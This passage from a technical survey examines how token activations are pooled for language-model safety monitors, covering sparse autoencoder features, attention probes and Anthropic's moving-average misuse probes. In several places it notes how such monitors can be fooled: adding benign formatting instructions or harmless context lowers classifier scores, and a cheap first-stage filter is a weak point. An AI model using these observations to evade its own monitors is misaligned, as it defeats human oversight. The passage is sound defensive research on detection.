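A probe reduces each activation to one score before any pooling. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead turns it into thousands of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number measures the strength of one learned feature, which might correspond to mentions of poison or to French text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) extracted such features from a one-layer transformer. Researchers have since trained SAEs on much larger models and built classifiers on the features. These classifiers have to pool every feature over the text, rather than a single score.

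### From activations to a sparse table

An SAE consists of an encoder, which computes the feature values, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, use a common design. For an activation $x$,

$$a = W(x-c)+b,\qquad f=\mathrm{TopK}_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(a)\big),\qquad \hat{x}=c+Df,$$

where $c$ is a constant vector that centres the activations. ReLU sets negative values to 0, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to 0. Each column of $D$ is the direction of one feature, so $\hat{x}$ is $c$ plus at most $k$ directions, each multiplied by its feature value. Training brings $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $x$. A feature fires at a token if its value there is above zero.

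In the OpenAI study *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained an SAE with about 512,000 features for GPT-4o and set $k$ to 64. A 1,000-token response becomes a table with 1,000 rows and about 512,000 columns, in which about one entry in 8,000 is nonzero.

TopK sets a faint feature to zero on any token where 64 others are stronger. For their classifiers, Tillman and Mossing replaced TopK with JumpReLU, which keeps every value above a fixed threshold. They set the threshold so that 64 features fire per token on average. A feature's value no longer depends on the other features, so a detector that uses 1,000 features doesn't need to compute the remaining 511,000.

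### Five ways to pool the table

A classifier needs the same number of inputs for every text, so each column of the table must become one number. The example below does this for four invented features over eight tokens.

| Feature | Values at the eight tokens | Maximum | Mean | Last token | Firings | Fired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
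| Chemistry | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| End of sentence | 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| French (a false firing) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The maximum keeps the strength of the poisoning feature but discards how often it fired, where it fired, and which features fired together. A response that discusses a lethal dose in one paragraph and a colleague's coffee in another can have the same maxima as one that describes putting the dose in the coffee.

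Multiplying the mean by the text's length recovers the total, but the first three features have the same mean. The number of firings shows that chemistry runs through the whole text, but it doesn't measure their strength, so the false firing counts as much as the real one.

Pooling by taking the last token keeps only the features active when the text ends, so the pooled vector can mainly reflect how texts end. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in most of its tests. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, they found a feature that separates the two with an AUROC of 0.82 but fires mostly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop.

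Binarisation records only whether a feature fired, so it discards the most information. A threshold above zero removes weak false firings, but its effect depends on how the developer pooled the values beforehand. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds up each feature's values over all tokens and records a 1 if the sum exceeds 1. In the table, this rule drops the French feature and keeps the others. But a feature that fires at 0.2 on ten tokens also passes, and more features pass in longer texts. The same threshold applied to the maximum would require the feature to exceed 1 on at least one token.

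The maximum suits features that a single phrase can trigger. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGLens, which detects claims in a model's answer that the retrieved documents don't support. One of its features in Llama-3.1-8B fires on unsupported numbers and dates, such as "at the age of 34" when the documents give no age. RAGLens takes each feature's maximum over the answer, so one such phrase can give the feature a high score.

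Each maximum also comes from a particular token, so the detector can locate the phrase responsible. Xiong and colleagues had Llama2-7B revise its answers using these locations. Of 45 answers that human annotators checked, 32 originally contained hallucinations. That number was 28 after a revision prompted only by a general warning, and 25 after a revision with the suspect phrases marked.

Taking the maximum over tokens makes less sense for raw activation dimensions than for SAE features. A large SAE feature value means that something is present, but a large value in a single raw dimension usually has no such meaning. The maximum also discards strongly negative values, which can be just as informative in a raw dimension.

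### False firings over a long response

If a feature fires wrongly on 1 token in 10,000, it gives a false alarm in about 9.5% of 1,000-token responses, as with the maximum token score. If a detector flags a response when any of 100 such features fires, and their errors are independent, only about 1 harmless response in 22,000 avoids being flagged. Keeping the FPR at 1% would then require each feature to fire wrongly on no more than about 1 token in 10 million. If all 100 features made their errors on the same tokens, the FPR would stay at 9.5%. Real features probably lie somewhere in between, since several may react to the same chemical term.

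A trained classifier is less fragile than this rule because it weights the features and adds them up. One could also require several features to fire. If the features' errors are independent, an average of 9.5 of the 100 features fire on a harmless response, and a rule that requires at least 18 has an FPR of 0.6%. But that rule would miss a harmful sentence that makes only three or four features fire.

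Xiong and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for the maximum when firings are rare. In their model, a feature fires at each token with probability $p_1$ in hallucinated answers and $p_0$ in faithful ones, and its strength when it fires has the same distribution in both. The question is how much information the maximum $\bar z$ carries about the label $\ell$. If a share $\pi$ of answers contains hallucinations and an answer has $T$ tokens, then approximately

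$$I(\bar z;\ell)\approx\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{2\ln 2}\cdot\frac{T(p_1-p_0)^2}{\bar p},\qquad \bar p=\tfrac12(p_1+p_0),$$

as long as $T\bar p$ is much smaller than 1. For example, if half the answers contain hallucinations and the feature fires on 2 tokens in 10,000 in those and 1 in 10,000 in the others, the maximum over 1,000 tokens carries about 0.012 bits. A perfect detector would have 1 bit, so such features are useful only in combination.

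The theorem shows that the maximum preserves rare evidence, but not that it is better than the sum. Where the theorem applies, most answers have at most one firing, so the maximum and the sum are equal. When firings are more frequent, the maximum can be worse. If a feature fires on 2% of tokens in hallucinated answers and 1% in faithful ones, it fires at least once in almost every 1,000-token answer of either kind, but it fires about 20 times in a hallucinated answer and about 10 times in a faithful one.

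RAGLens also works better when the theorem's main assumption fails. Xiong and colleagues compared ordinary feature values with the values $a$ before the SAE sets most of them to zero. With Llama-3.2-1B, using $a$ raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on hallucinated and faithful answers) on all three datasets, by 2 percentage points on RAGTruth, 4 on AggreFact and 12 on TofuEval. Setting values to zero may therefore remove faint evidence as well as noise. However, Tillman and Mossing found no substantial difference between the two kinds of values in their own max-pooled classifiers.

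### Selecting features when the decisive one is rare

Most developers keep only a subset of the features, because there are hundreds of thousands of them and often only a few hundred labeled texts. Kantamneni and colleagues keep the features with the largest absolute difference in mean value between positive and negative texts.

Ranking features by the difference between their class averages can discard a decisive feature if the developer averages over tokens first. Suppose a feature fires on only one token of every harmful 1,000-token response, with a value of 10, and never fires in harmless responses. Its token average differs between the classes by only 0.01. A chemistry feature that averages 1 in harmful responses and 0.5 in harmless ones differs by 0.5, so it ranks far higher despite being much less reliable. If the developer takes the maximum over tokens first, the decisive feature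 differs by 10. Tillman and Mossing always pool in this order.

Taking the maximum first doesn't help if the feature fires in only a few of the harmful responses. If it fires in 1% of them, the difference in its average maximum between harmful and harmless responses falls from 10 to 0.1. A vague feature whose maximum averages 3 in harmful responses and 2.5 in harmless ones then ranks higher.

Xiong and colleagues rank features by the mutual information between each feature's maximum over the response and the label, which is the quantity in the theorem above. This criterion also favours common features. On balanced data, a feature that fires in 1% of harmful responses and never in harmless ones provides 0.005 bits of information about the label. A feature that fires in 60% of harmful responses and 40% of harmless ones provides 0.029 bits, even though 40% of the responses it flags would be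 harmless.

The published experiments show little sign of such losses, but they were not designed to find them. Tillman and Mossing got the best results with about 1,000 features, though the number made little difference, and 10 features were competitive for detecting harassment when training data was plentiful. When Xiong and colleagues reduced the number of features from 1,024 to 1, performance fell gradually, and much more slowly than with randomly chosen features. Kantamneni and colleagues saw AUROC rise on almost every dataset as they kept more features, so their ranking leaves out some useful features, but this doesn't show whether those features are rare. A loss would be hard to see in any case. Tillman and Mossing's harassment test set has 149 positive texts, so a feature that is decisive in 1% of them would affect one or two.

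Gallifant and colleagues avoid the selection step by keeping every feature after binarisation. Binarisation gives a feature the value 1 if its summed activation exceeds the threshold, whether it fired on one token or throughout the response.

### Massive activations

A few tokens, often including the first one in the text, have activations far larger than the rest. These massive activations create attention sinks, which are tokens that draw attention from other tokens largely regardless of content. Delisle and Tan studied the middle layers of ten models and found that, because of these outliers, a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in activations.

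An SAE must reproduce this direction to keep its reconstruction error low. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active features point partly along it. The set of features that do this depends heavily on the SAE's random initialization. In the five most affected models, Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the language model's predictions. On average, at least 43 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained from a different initialization.

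A feature with a massive activation at the first token of every text can distort a pooled vector. Suppose a feature has the value 500 at the first token and 5 wherever a relevant phrase occurs. Its maximum is 500 whether or not the phrase occurs, and binarisation always gives 1. The first token adds 5 to the mean in a text of 100 tokens but only 0.5 in a text of 1,000, so the mean partly measures length. Using only the last token's value avoids the problem unless that token also has a massive activation.

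Ordinary probes can have a similar problem. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their probe for ChatGPT-written text over more than 2.5 million tokens of other text. Among tokens that occurred at least ten times, the marker that opens each text had the highest average score, so taking the maximum over all tokens would often return the marker's score. They had trained the probe only on last tokens, which may explain this result equally as well as massive activations do.

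The simplest remedy is to leave out the first token, which detectors that pool only over the response do automatically. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share is still 99.7%, because massive activations also occur at other tokens. For Qwen, one can exclude activations whose length is more than, say, ten times the median, which removes about 0.8% of them in the early and middle layers. Delisle and Tan instead subtract the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the output.

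Their remedy changed classifiers' mean accuracy across four text classification tasks by less than one percentage point in every model. The classifiers used 20 features averaged over up to 64 tokens. This was a mild test for pooling because they chose the features by mutual information, which ranks a feature low if its value is nearly the same in every text, and because an average is less sensitive to one extreme token than a maximum is. The distortion of max-pooled classifiers is therefore plausible but unproven.

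### How much of the SAE advantage comes from pooling

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, October 2024) reported that classifiers on SAE features could match or slightly beat probes on raw activations. Later findings conflict on whether this holds in general, and the studies pooled the two kinds of input in different ways.

| Study | Texts | Pooling of SAE features | Pooling of raw activations | Same rule for both? |
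|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Prompts | Maximum; last token | Maximum; last token | Yes |
| Kantamneni and colleagues, main tests | Input texts | Last token | Last token | Yes |
| Kantamneni and colleagues, follow-up | Input texts | Maximum or last token | Last token; then also learned weights | No, but each side could use a suitable rule |
| Gallifant and colleagues | Prompts and other input texts | Sum, then binarised; top features per token | Last token | No |
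| Tillman and Mossing | User texts, conversations, model answers | Maximum | Last token | Only in side tests |
| Xiong and colleagues | Model answers | Maximum | Varies, as the rivals are complete published detectors | No |

In a note they present as preliminary, Bricken and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic prompts about biological weapons. Max-pooled SAE features beat raw activations on every synthetic test set, but on prompts written by people, using the last token worked better. Max-pooling both inputs puts raw activations at a disadvantage. Tillman and Mossing found that it made their raw probes worse, and Kantamneni and colleagues also report poor results. However, the maximum worked best on two of the three topics in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, where the texts were single sentences and each maximum covered few tokens.

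Bricken and colleagues suspect that taking each feature's maximum causes overfitting, because it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt as using the last token does. One feature that fired on instructions about academic formatting counted as evidence that a prompt was harmless. When Bricken and colleagues added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, in three versions each, both the SAE classifier and the raw probe rated almost all of them harmless. Pooling features by maximum doesn't protect against this attack. If the formatting feature has a negative weight, one added sentence can lower the classifier's output, whereas added text can't lower the maximum of a single score computed at each token.

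Gallifant and colleagues found that binarised SAE features outperformed probes on raw activations at detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text. However, the SAE classifier used every token while the raw probe used only the last one, so this advantage could come entirely from pooling. Kantamneni and colleagues found that binarisation with the same threshold of 1 made their results worse, but their method was slightly different because they applied the threshold to the maximum rather than the sum.

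Tillman and Mossing separated the effect of pooling from that of the SAE. For violence and harassment, max-pooling substantially improved classifiers on SAE features but not those on raw activations. With enough training data, the max-pooled SAE classifiers beat probes on raw last-token activations. But for sentiment in film reviews, SAE features worked better at the last token than with max-pooling. They suggest that the last token already contains most of the sentiment signal and the other tokens mainly add noise.

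Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE classifiers with raw probes, including one that can use the whole text. In their main tests on 113 datasets, adding SAE classifiers to the available methods didn't improve average AUROC, even when only 5% of the examples were positive. In a follow-up, last-token SAE classifiers beat the raw baselines on 2.2% of datasets, and max-pooled ones did so on 19.6%. The SAE share fell to 8.7% when the researchers added a raw probe that learns how much weight to give each token. The paper describes a sample of 60 datasets, but its results table lists 46, and the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. These counts are too small for the exact percentages to be informative, but giving the raw probe a better pooling rule removed more than half of the gain from max pooling.

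RAGLens has the largest reported lead over other detectors. On RAGTruth answers from Llama2-7B, its AUROC is 0.841, compared with 0.746 for the next best detector. The lead is smaller on the Dolly dataset with Llama2-13B, where the scores are 0.857 and 0.842. RAGLens differs from the other detectors in its features, pooling and final classifier, so we can't tell from these scores how much the SAE contributed.

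SAE features may have an advantage on unfamiliar kinds of text, but here too the results conflict. Bricken and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.96 for features and 0.90 for raw activations on prompts translated into other languages or encodings. Tillman and Mossing found that SAE classifiers sometimes generalised worse than last-token probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that detects "living room" almost perfectly in English but doesn't fire on the French translation, so no pooling rule could use that feature to detect the phrase in French.

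All these studies report AUROC, accuracy or F1 (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms), so they don't show which method would catch more cases at an FPR of 0.1%. Since Tillman and Mossing didn't test a raw probe with learned token weights, part of the advantage they found for SAE features may come from pooling.

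## Attention pooling: learning which tokens count

A probe that learns its own token weights is called an attention probe, after the mechanism that language models use to combine information across tokens. McKenzie and colleagues and the research group EleutherAI both trace it to Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, who included one in their comparison with SAE classifiers. Its weights depend on the content of each token, so it could in principle pick out a few signal tokens in a long answer. Experiments so far don't clearly show whether it learns to do this.

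### One vector for the weight, another for the score

The attention probe keeps the linear token score $z_t=w^\top x_t$ and adds a second learned vector $q$, the query. The query gives each token an attention score $a_t$, a softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to 1, and the pooled score $Z$ is the weighted average of the token scores:

$$a_t=q^\top x_t,\qquad \omega_t=\frac{e^{a_t}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}},\qquad Z=\sum_t \omega_t z_t.$$

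Training adjusts $w$ and $q$ together, using only response-level labels. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* averages the activations using the attention weights and then scores the result. This gives the same answer as scoring each token and then averaging the scores with those weights, as it does for the mean.

The softmax-weighted mean computes its weights from $z_t/\phi$, where the attention probe uses $a_t$. A token's score then determines both its evidence and its weight, so high-scoring tokens always get the most weight and the result can't fall below the plain mean. An attention probe's result can, because its weights don't have to follow the token scores. Suppose four tokens have token scores of 0, 6, 0 and −2 and attention scores of 0, 1, 0 and 3. The plain mean is 1, and the softmax-weighted mean at temperature 1 is 5.97. The attention probe gives −0.96, because the last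 token receives 81% of the weight.

McKenzie and colleagues show both outcomes in real prompts. In one, "money" and "launder" had high token scores and high attention scores, and the probe classified the prompt as high-stakes. In another, "jammer" had a high token score, but "research" and "purposes" had the highest attention scores, and the probe classified the prompt as low-stakes. A separate query lets the probe account for words that change the meaning of others, but it also lets users lower the score by adding harmless-sounding words. In tests by hand, McKenzie and colleagues found that a harmless context could lower the score of a dangerous request, as when a request for a Barcelona itinerary came before one for instructions on harassing people.

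Setting $q=0$ weights every token equally, which gives the mean. Setting $q=w/\phi$ gives the softmax rule, which approaches the maximum as $\phi$ shrinks towards 0. With ideal training, an attention probe would therefore fit its training data at least as well as any of these rules. If it does worse on new texts, the likely causes are the training procedure, too little data, or a difference between the training texts and the new ones.

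A single query can only favour tokens that lie in one direction of activation space. EleutherAI therefore uses several heads, each with its own query $q_h$, scoring vector $w_h$ and position slope $c_h$, and adds up their results:

$$Z=\sum_h\sum_t \omega_{h,t}\,w_h^\top x_t,\qquad \omega_{h,t}=\frac{e^{q_h^\top x_t+c_h t}}{\sum_j e^{q_h^\top x_j+c_h j}}.$$

One head could give more weight to names of poisons and another to doses. The slope $c_h$ lets a head give more weight to early or late tokens. With $c_h=0.1$, a token ten places later gets 2.7 times the weight if the attention scores are equal. A very large positive slope puts nearly all the weight on the last token.

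### Six rules on high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues compared attention pooling with five fixed rules for detecting high-stakes interactions, such as requests for medical advice. The rules were the mean, the maximum, the last token, the maximum of rolling means, and the softmax-weighted mean.

The researchers trained the probes on about 8,000 synthetic texts, averaging about 100 tokens, that GPT-4o wrote in four languages. They removed ambiguous cases and texts dominated by telltale words such as "minor". For each rule, they trained three probes on activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on six datasets from other sources, which GPT-4o labeled.

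| Test set | Type of text | Texts | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with a chatbot, some with harmful requests | 2,984 | 276 |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations involving software tools | 734 | 804 |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | 604 | 785 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 328 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 170 |
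| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to elicit harmful answers | 1,513 | 23 |

Llama read all these texts as input, so the probes were not tested on its own outputs. They reached an AUROC above 0.99 on held-out synthetic texts, and the attention probe averaged 0.916 on the six test sets. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, with only small differences between them. Attention had the highest average on the development data, above 0.95, but softmax was slightly ahead on the test sets. Using only the last token consistently did poorly. Max and rolling-mean pooling nearly matched the best methods on MTS Dialog, where McKenzie and colleagues suggest that specific words may determine the stakes. MTS Dialog is also the smallest dataset, so chance may have contributed.

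They explain the ranking by arguing that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all its tokens, and that only the three leading rules use them all. If so, the evidence is not sparse. In one of their synthetic examples, a user asks for help assessing the risk that a dam will fail. That situation could affect the activations of most later tokens, unlike the two harmful sentences in the pesticide essay.

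The experiment can't show how the rules compare on sparse evidence, for two further reasons. Each probe was trained under its own pooling rule, so the maximum may have done poorly partly because it is harder to train with. The softmax rule used a temperature of 5, which makes it close to a plain mean unless the token scores differ by several points, so the three leading probes may have computed similar averages.

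The mean probe did best on smaller training sets, and the attention and softmax probes overtook it only with more examples. The attention probe may need more data because $q$ doubles its number of parameters.

### Evidence in different places

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compares last-token, mean and attention pooling on three behaviours, using the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. For high-stakes conversations, it uses training data and one test set from McKenzie and colleagues. For deception, characters in the main test set answer a question either honestly or with a lie. For sycophancy, the probe must detect replies that agree with a user's false claim. All the replies were written in advance rather than generated by the model during the test.

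The table gives the AUROC of the logistic-regression probes on test sets that differ from the training data.

| Behaviour | Last token | Mean | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes (Anthropic HH-RLHF) | 0.686 | 0.774 | 0.755 |
| Deception (Roleplaying) | 0.554 | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| Sycophancy (arithmetic) | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.861 |

The sycophancy replies come closest to the sparse case. They follow a template such as "I think 18 − 12 = 5", so a sycophantic reply differs from a candid one mainly in the final answer. Averaging the tokens dilutes this difference with the shared wording. In one example, the attention probe put 38% of its weight on the answer token, whereas the mean would give each token about 8% in a reply of a dozen tokens.

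Attention pooling has a small lead over mean pooling at detecting sycophancy, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. The lead disappears at an FPR of 1%, where all three logistic-regression probes catch about 5% of sycophantic replies. A simpler probe, which scores the last token along the difference between the two classes' average activations, did better. It reached an AUROC of 0.879 and caught 20% of sycophantic replies at the same FPR. If a developer already knows which tokens contain the evidence, learning the token weights may be unnecessary.

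The paper's probes also ignore the markers that separate conversation turns, because these made up 53% of the tokens in a high-stakes training example and were identical in both classes. Ignoring them removes some dilution before any pooling.

EleutherAI tested attention probes on two collections of classification datasets, using activations from the small models Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. In the first collection, which includes product reviews, news and jailbreak prompts, probes on the mean activation generally beat probes on the last token. Attention probes with eight heads mostly beat the mean probes, while those with one head had mixed results. In the second collection, last-token probes generally beat mean probes. One head was enough for an attention probe to beat the mean probes, but even attention probes with eight heads were not clearly better than last-token probes, although an attention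 probe with an extreme position slope is a last-token probe.

EleutherAI concludes that attention probes are mostly comparable to whichever of the two simple rules suits the dataset. This is a modest gain, useful to a developer who doesn't know which rule to choose. The gain also depends on how the simple probes are trained. The mean probes improved when EleutherAI trained them with LBFGS instead of AdamW, the optimiser it used for the attention probes. The eight-head attention probes beat every mean probe trained with AdamW and most of those trained with LBFGS. These tests measured accuracy, so they give little evidence of performance at a low FPR.

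EleutherAI also measured the entropy of the probes' attention weights, which is highest when all tokens have equal weight. Entropy generally rose with the number of heads, so part of the benefit of extra heads may come from combining several broad averages rather than from concentrating on fewer tokens.

Researchers also use learned pooling to predict properties of whole texts. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) uses it to predict the topic, theme, style and narrative features of short stories from the activations of small language models. For all but the smallest model, the probes predicted these labels better than GPT-4o-mini did from the text. This comparison doesn't show how much the learned weights contributed.

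### When unsafe answers are rare

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports the clearest negative result. Bakker and Louizos wanted to train a probe on one language model and use it on another, whose activations have different coordinates. To do this, they described each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. Two models given the same 600 anchors then produce vectors with matching coordinates.

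This experiment tested the models' own outputs, which the previous experiments did not. Six models answered prompts from two datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, and a separate safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. The probes had 600 training examples per dataset for each model. On BeaverTails, between 2% and 12% of a model's answers were unsafe, which implies only about 12 to 73 unsafe training examples per model.

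With anchored features and no correction for this imbalance, attention pooling was consistently worse than mean pooling. The AUROC gaps were large on both datasets, whether the probe was used on the model it was trained on or on another one. Class balancing, which gives the two classes equal total weight in training, helped the attention probes substantially but didn't help the mean probes overall. Even with class balancing, attention pooling came close to mean pooling only in AUROC on BeaverTails when the probe was used on another model. It remained clearly worse in the other comparisons, including the share of unsafe answers caught at a 10% FPR.

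Bakker and Louizos suggest that an attention probe has to learn which tokens to pool as well as how to classify them. If unsafe answers are rare, the probe can achieve a low training loss by fitting the safe ones, so it has little pressure to find the tokens that reveal the others. The training equations make this more concrete. For a text with label $y$ (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) and predicted probability $p$, one training step pushes the attention score of token $t$ in proportion to

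$$(y-p)\,\omega_t\,(z_t-Z).$$

Training raises the attention scores of tokens whose own scores exceed the pooled score if the text is unsafe, and lowers them if it is safe. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the texts is unsafe and the probe starts by predicting $\pi$ for every text. The average increase in the attention scores of tokens that distinguish the unsafe texts is then proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$. This factor is 0.25 in a balanced dataset and 0.0196 if 2% of the texts are unsafe, which is nearly 13 times smaller. Class balancing restores it to 0.25 but doesn't add new examples of unsafe answers.

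The push is also weaker in longer texts. If the probe starts with equal weights, $\omega_t$ is $1/n$. With five signal tokens that score 6 and all others at 0, the product $\omega_t(z_t-Z)$ for each signal token is 0.057 in a text of 100 tokens and 0.006 in one of 1,000. Dilution therefore affects how the weights are learned, even if the trained weights could avoid it.

The results on length fit this account only partly. On BeaverTails, attention pooling came closest to mean pooling on short answers and did much worse on long ones. Class balancing and a stronger penalty on large weights narrowed the gap for long answers when the probe was transferred to another model. On Toxic-chat, however, the gap after balancing was largest for medium-length answers.

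Weak pressure also can't be the whole explanation, because a probe whose weights stayed nearly equal would perform about as well as the mean. A probe that does much worse must have learned misleading weights or a poor scoring vector. With a few dozen unsafe examples to learn from, it could easily have come to rely on tokens that are common in those examples by chance. Training may also have been too short, since at most 20 passes over 600 texts in batches of 64 give no more than 200 steps. Bakker and Louizos didn't isolate the cause.

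They report, however, that attention pooling came close to mean pooling in AUROC and at low false-positive rates when it used ordinary activations from the same model. The safety datasets had the same shortage of unsafe answers in that test, so imbalance alone doesn't explain the failure, which depended on combining attention pooling with anchored features.

### Conditions for useful weights

Attention pooling needs enough positive examples to learn the query, though the experiments support this only indirectly. McKenzie and colleagues varied the size of a roughly balanced training set, and Bakker and Louizos changed the weight of the rare class. Neither study varied only the number of positive examples, so neither establishes a minimum. A mean probe is the safer choice when a developer has only a few dozen positive examples, because it has fewer parameters and performed better on small training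 sets.

Training on texts about as long as those in use should also help, because every additional token takes some weight from the others. Suppose a single signal token has an attention score 6 higher than every ordinary token. It gets 80% of the weight in a text of 100 tokens but only 4% in one of 10,000. To keep half the weight, it would need a lead of 4.6 in the short text and 9.2 in the long one. Training only on short texts doesn't push a probe to learn the larger lead. This is an inference from the formula. In the study by McKenzie and colleagues, attention still worked well on datasets whose texts were about eight times as long as the training texts, but the evidence in those texts was probably spread throughout. Google DeepMind's Gemini probes provide a much harder test on very long prompts.

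Attention pooling also needs the evidence to look similar across texts, because the query finds new signal tokens only if their activations resemble those it learned to favour. The results in *Probing and Steering* are consistent with this but don't test it directly. On held-out high-stakes texts of the same kind as the training data, attention detected 94% at an FPR of 1%, compared with 86% for the mean. On the chatbot conversations, attention detected 7% and the mean 5%. On deception, attention scored 0.989 and the mean 0.974 on a small test set where, as in training, only the instructions distinguished honest from deceptive cases. When the lie was in the answer itself, attention scored lower than the mean. The scoring vector may have transferred poorly too, so we can't tell from these results how much of the loss came from the weights. To find out, one could keep the scoring vector fixed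 and retrain only the query on the new texts.

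## Anthropic's misuse probes: from averages to moving windows

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published two designs for probes that detect attempts to get help with weapons. He et al., some of whom were supported by Anthropic's fellowship programme, later proposed a third. Each design combines tokens differently to correct an error in the one before. The first addresses dilution in long prompts, the second addresses false spikes and harmless passages labelled harmful, and the third addresses technical vocabulary in harmless conversations.

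### Trained on the mean, scored at the peak

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues studied probes as a less expensive alternative to a separate safety filter. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet, whereas a probe reuses activations that Sonnet computes anyway. They tested only prompts, which make up most of the tokens a deployed system processes.

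Their training set had about 70,000 prompts, half seeking information about building biological weapons and half harmless. Claude 3.5 models wrote all of them, following a written list of permitted and forbidden content. About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts came from a fixed set of dangerous questions. Another 2,500 came from people who had tried to break an earlier safeguard and obtained a harmful answer. The harmless test prompts included many that only sound dangerous, so false alarms were more common than they would be on ordinary traffic.

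The simplest probe averages the activations over the prompt, both in training and in use. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report that it does worse on long inputs because averaging dilutes the signal. They kept the training and changed only the scoring. The new method converts each token's score to a probability, takes an exponential moving average (EMA) of these probabilities, and scores the prompt by the EMA's peak. They gave each new token a weight of 0.5 because that worked best in preliminary experiments.

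This average depends mostly on the last few tokens. After a harmless stretch with probabilities near 0, one token with a probability of 1 raises it to 0.5, two in a row raise it to 0.75, and four raise it to 0.94. For independent noise, an EMA with weight $\alpha$ smooths as much as a plain average over $(2-\alpha)/\alpha$ tokens, which is three tokens here, so the rule is close to the maximum. But because it averages probabilities rather than raw scores, no single token can raise it by more than 0.5, however extreme its raw score.

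The third probe appends a question about harmful biological content and reads the last token. The table compares all three probes with dedicated classifiers, which are smaller language models trained for the task. Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models secret, so some of the compute figures are only illustrative.

| Detector | Cost, as a share of the guarded model's | Log-space AUROC |
|---|---|---|
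| Mean probe | 0.1% | Below a dedicated classifier costing 0.6% |
| EMA probe | 0.1% | Between dedicated classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Appended-question probe | 3% | About the same as the EMA probe |
| Guarded model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% | About the same as a dedicated classifier costing 25% |

The mean and EMA probes are trained in the same way, so the gap between them comes mainly from the pooling rule at test time, which makes this one of the cleaner comparisons of pooling rules in the literature. Switching from the mean to the EMA takes almost no extra compute, yet it moved the probe's performance from below the weakest dedicated classifier to above one that uses more than three times as much compute.

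Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also used the probes as a first filter. If the filter passes a share $f$ of harmless prompts to a second classifier, the total compute is that of the first stage plus $f$ times that of the second. For example, if the EMA probe passes 5% of them to a classifier as large as the guarded model, the total is 5.1% of the guarded model's compute. In their tests, such arrangements used less than a tenth of the large classifier's compute without a significant loss of performance. With a compute budget below 5%, the EMA probe was the best first stage. Some combinations did slightly better than the large classifier alone, probably because the two made different mistakes and the probe screened out harmless prompts that the classifier would have flagged.

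Nobody tried to defeat the probes in these tests. The 2,500 prompts came from people who had attacked Claude 3.5 models without knowing about these detectors, while the probes read activations from Claude 3 Sonnet. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are part of the model under attack. A first-stage filter adds another weak point, because the stronger classifier never runs on prompts that the filter passes.

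### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues moved from classifying prompts to classifying exchanges. Their probe scores each token of the response as the model produces it, and the system can stop the response as soon as the running score crosses a threshold. The activations also reflect the prompt, which helps because some responses look harmless without it. Appending a question would be awkward here because the model would have to process it again every time the system needed a decision.

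A probe that classifies an answer before it is finished needs reliable scores for incomplete text, but the training labels describe whole exchanges. Suppose two answers open with the same paragraph on the history of pesticides, then one continues with instructions for poisoning someone and the other with farming regulations. The activations in the shared paragraph are identical because the model computes them before the texts differ. If training copies each exchange's label to every token, the probe is trained on the same activations once as harmful and once as harmless. The best it can do is predict a 0.5 probability of harm throughout a harmless paragraph.

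Cunningham, Wei and colleagues solve this by changing how much each position counts in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. They first average the token scores over the latest $M=16$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t=\frac1M\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

They then compare each average with the label of the exchange, using the ordinary loss for yes-or-no predictions, $\ell$, and weight the results by a softmax:

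$$L=\sum_t \omega_t\,\ell\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad \omega_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}.$$

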